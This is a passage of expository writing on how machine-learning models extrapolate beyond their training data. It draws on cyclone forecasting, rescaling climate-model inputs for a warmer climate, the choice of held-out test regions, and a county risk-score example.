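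This fits the earlier result, since a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. But Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove any storms from the training data, so their results don't show whether newer models would forecast strong cyclones after training only on weak ones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (October 2026) still described it as an open question whether models trained on data can produce events more extreme than any in that data.

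Chalumeau and colleagues found that a model can learn the relation between variables better than their range of values. The two models had trained first on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and then on a second dataset with stronger storms. Their intensity forecasts stayed close to ERA5's values, but after the researchers adjusted for the difference in intensity, wind and pressure varied together as they did in the second dataset.

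### Rescaling the inputs for a warmer climate

If a relation still holds in unvisited states but the input values there are new, one remedy is to rescale the inputs so that their values stay within the range already seen. Tom Beucler and colleagues tried this in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021). Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes too large to contain individual clouds, so they need a rule for the combined effect of small-scale processes. A neural network can learn such a rule from detailed simulations, but it may have to make predictions for a warmer climate than the one it learned from.

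A cubic metre of air can hold about 17 grams of water vapour at 20°C and about 30 grams at 30°C. A network trained at 20°C therefore has no training examples with 24 grams. At 30°C, 24 grams gives a relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the most the air can hold, of about 80%, which occurs many times in the training data. If the small-scale processes depend on relative humidity, using it as the input instead of grams of vapour lets the network interpolate rather than extrapolate.

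The researchers trained networks on a simulated cold climate and tested them on a simulated warm one. With ordinary inputs, the mean squared error rose about tenfold in the warm tropics. After they rescaled temperature, humidity and the heat carried by evaporation, the error came within about 25% of that of a network trained on the warm climate.

All the networks had low errors in the cold climate, so tests there would not have shown which inputs to use. That choice came from physics. A wrong rescaling could give equally confident predictions, as did the choice of distance that made f(2) equal f(0) in the running example. Both climates were simulations, so the result shows only that the rescaling suits the simulated atmosphere, and the real one could differ in ways the simulation leaves out.

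Sun and colleagues are cautious about building conservation laws and symmetries into large weather models. They write that this has worked in toy models and idealized systems, but that nobody has demonstrated it in the leading models. One remedy they consider more promising is to steer a physics-based simulation towards very strong storms and add the results to the training data. This would shift the extrapolation from the network to the simulation.

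### Regions that researchers choose to withhold

Researchers test these predictions by hiding part of the existing data, so they can't check predictions about states nobody has observed. Sun and colleagues hid storms of Category 3 and above and tested forecasts of Category 5 storms, but forecasters also need to know about storms stronger than any on record. Applying the Category 5 result to those storms assumes that extrapolating beyond the record is like extrapolating from weaker storms to Category 5. Hidden regions can also be unusually similar to the visible ones. Khan and colleagues hid page visits from the same hour of Yahoo traffic as the visits they kept, and Rotational Reacher is designed so that the hidden angles obey the same symmetry as the visible ones.

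The choice of region can even reverse the conclusion. Testing FourCastNet only by removing one ocean's storms would have given a fairly optimistic result, while testing it only by removing strong storms everywhere would have given a bleak one. The network design and the type of storm were the same in both tests, but only the first left strong storms driven by the same process in the data. A user therefore has to ask whether the data contain strong storms driven by the same process as those in the region of interest before relying on either result.

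A large number of forecasts can make such tests look more conclusive than they are. Each version of the network made thousands of forecasts, but the researchers withheld storms from only two individual oceans. By the same reasoning as with the 99 tested robots, a third region that resembles these two has a one-in-three chance of being harder to predict than either, and more forecasts for the first two won't reduce that chance. Similarly, the Mexican data cover many families but test only one subsidy programme.

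Researchers may also already know the results they hold out for testing. The experimental results from Mexico existed when Todd and Wolpin tested their model, and leaving results out of the estimation doesn't prevent researchers' knowledge of them from influencing which model they choose. Testing on new events avoids this problem, since nobody training a weather model before 2025 could have adjusted it to that year's cyclones. Sun and colleagues warn more generally that weak comparisons and selective reporting lead to overoptimism, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model can extrapolate to unseen extremes.

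A failure on hidden data is easier to interpret. The cyclone experiment refutes the claim that good forecasts of ordinary weather guarantee good forecasts of unseen extremes, even though it involves only one network and one kind of storm.

Dane County has no outcomes to hold out for a test, because the rule flagged every high-scoring arrestee. The county could instead check the assumption in stages by raising the threshold from 4 to 5 before considering 6. If it kept showing the sheet in a random half of cases, the unflagged arrestees with 4 points would show whether the effect changes as little from 3 points to 4 as it did from 0 to 3. That would test the constant of 0.016 at the edge of the visited region, where a small error matters less than at 5 points.
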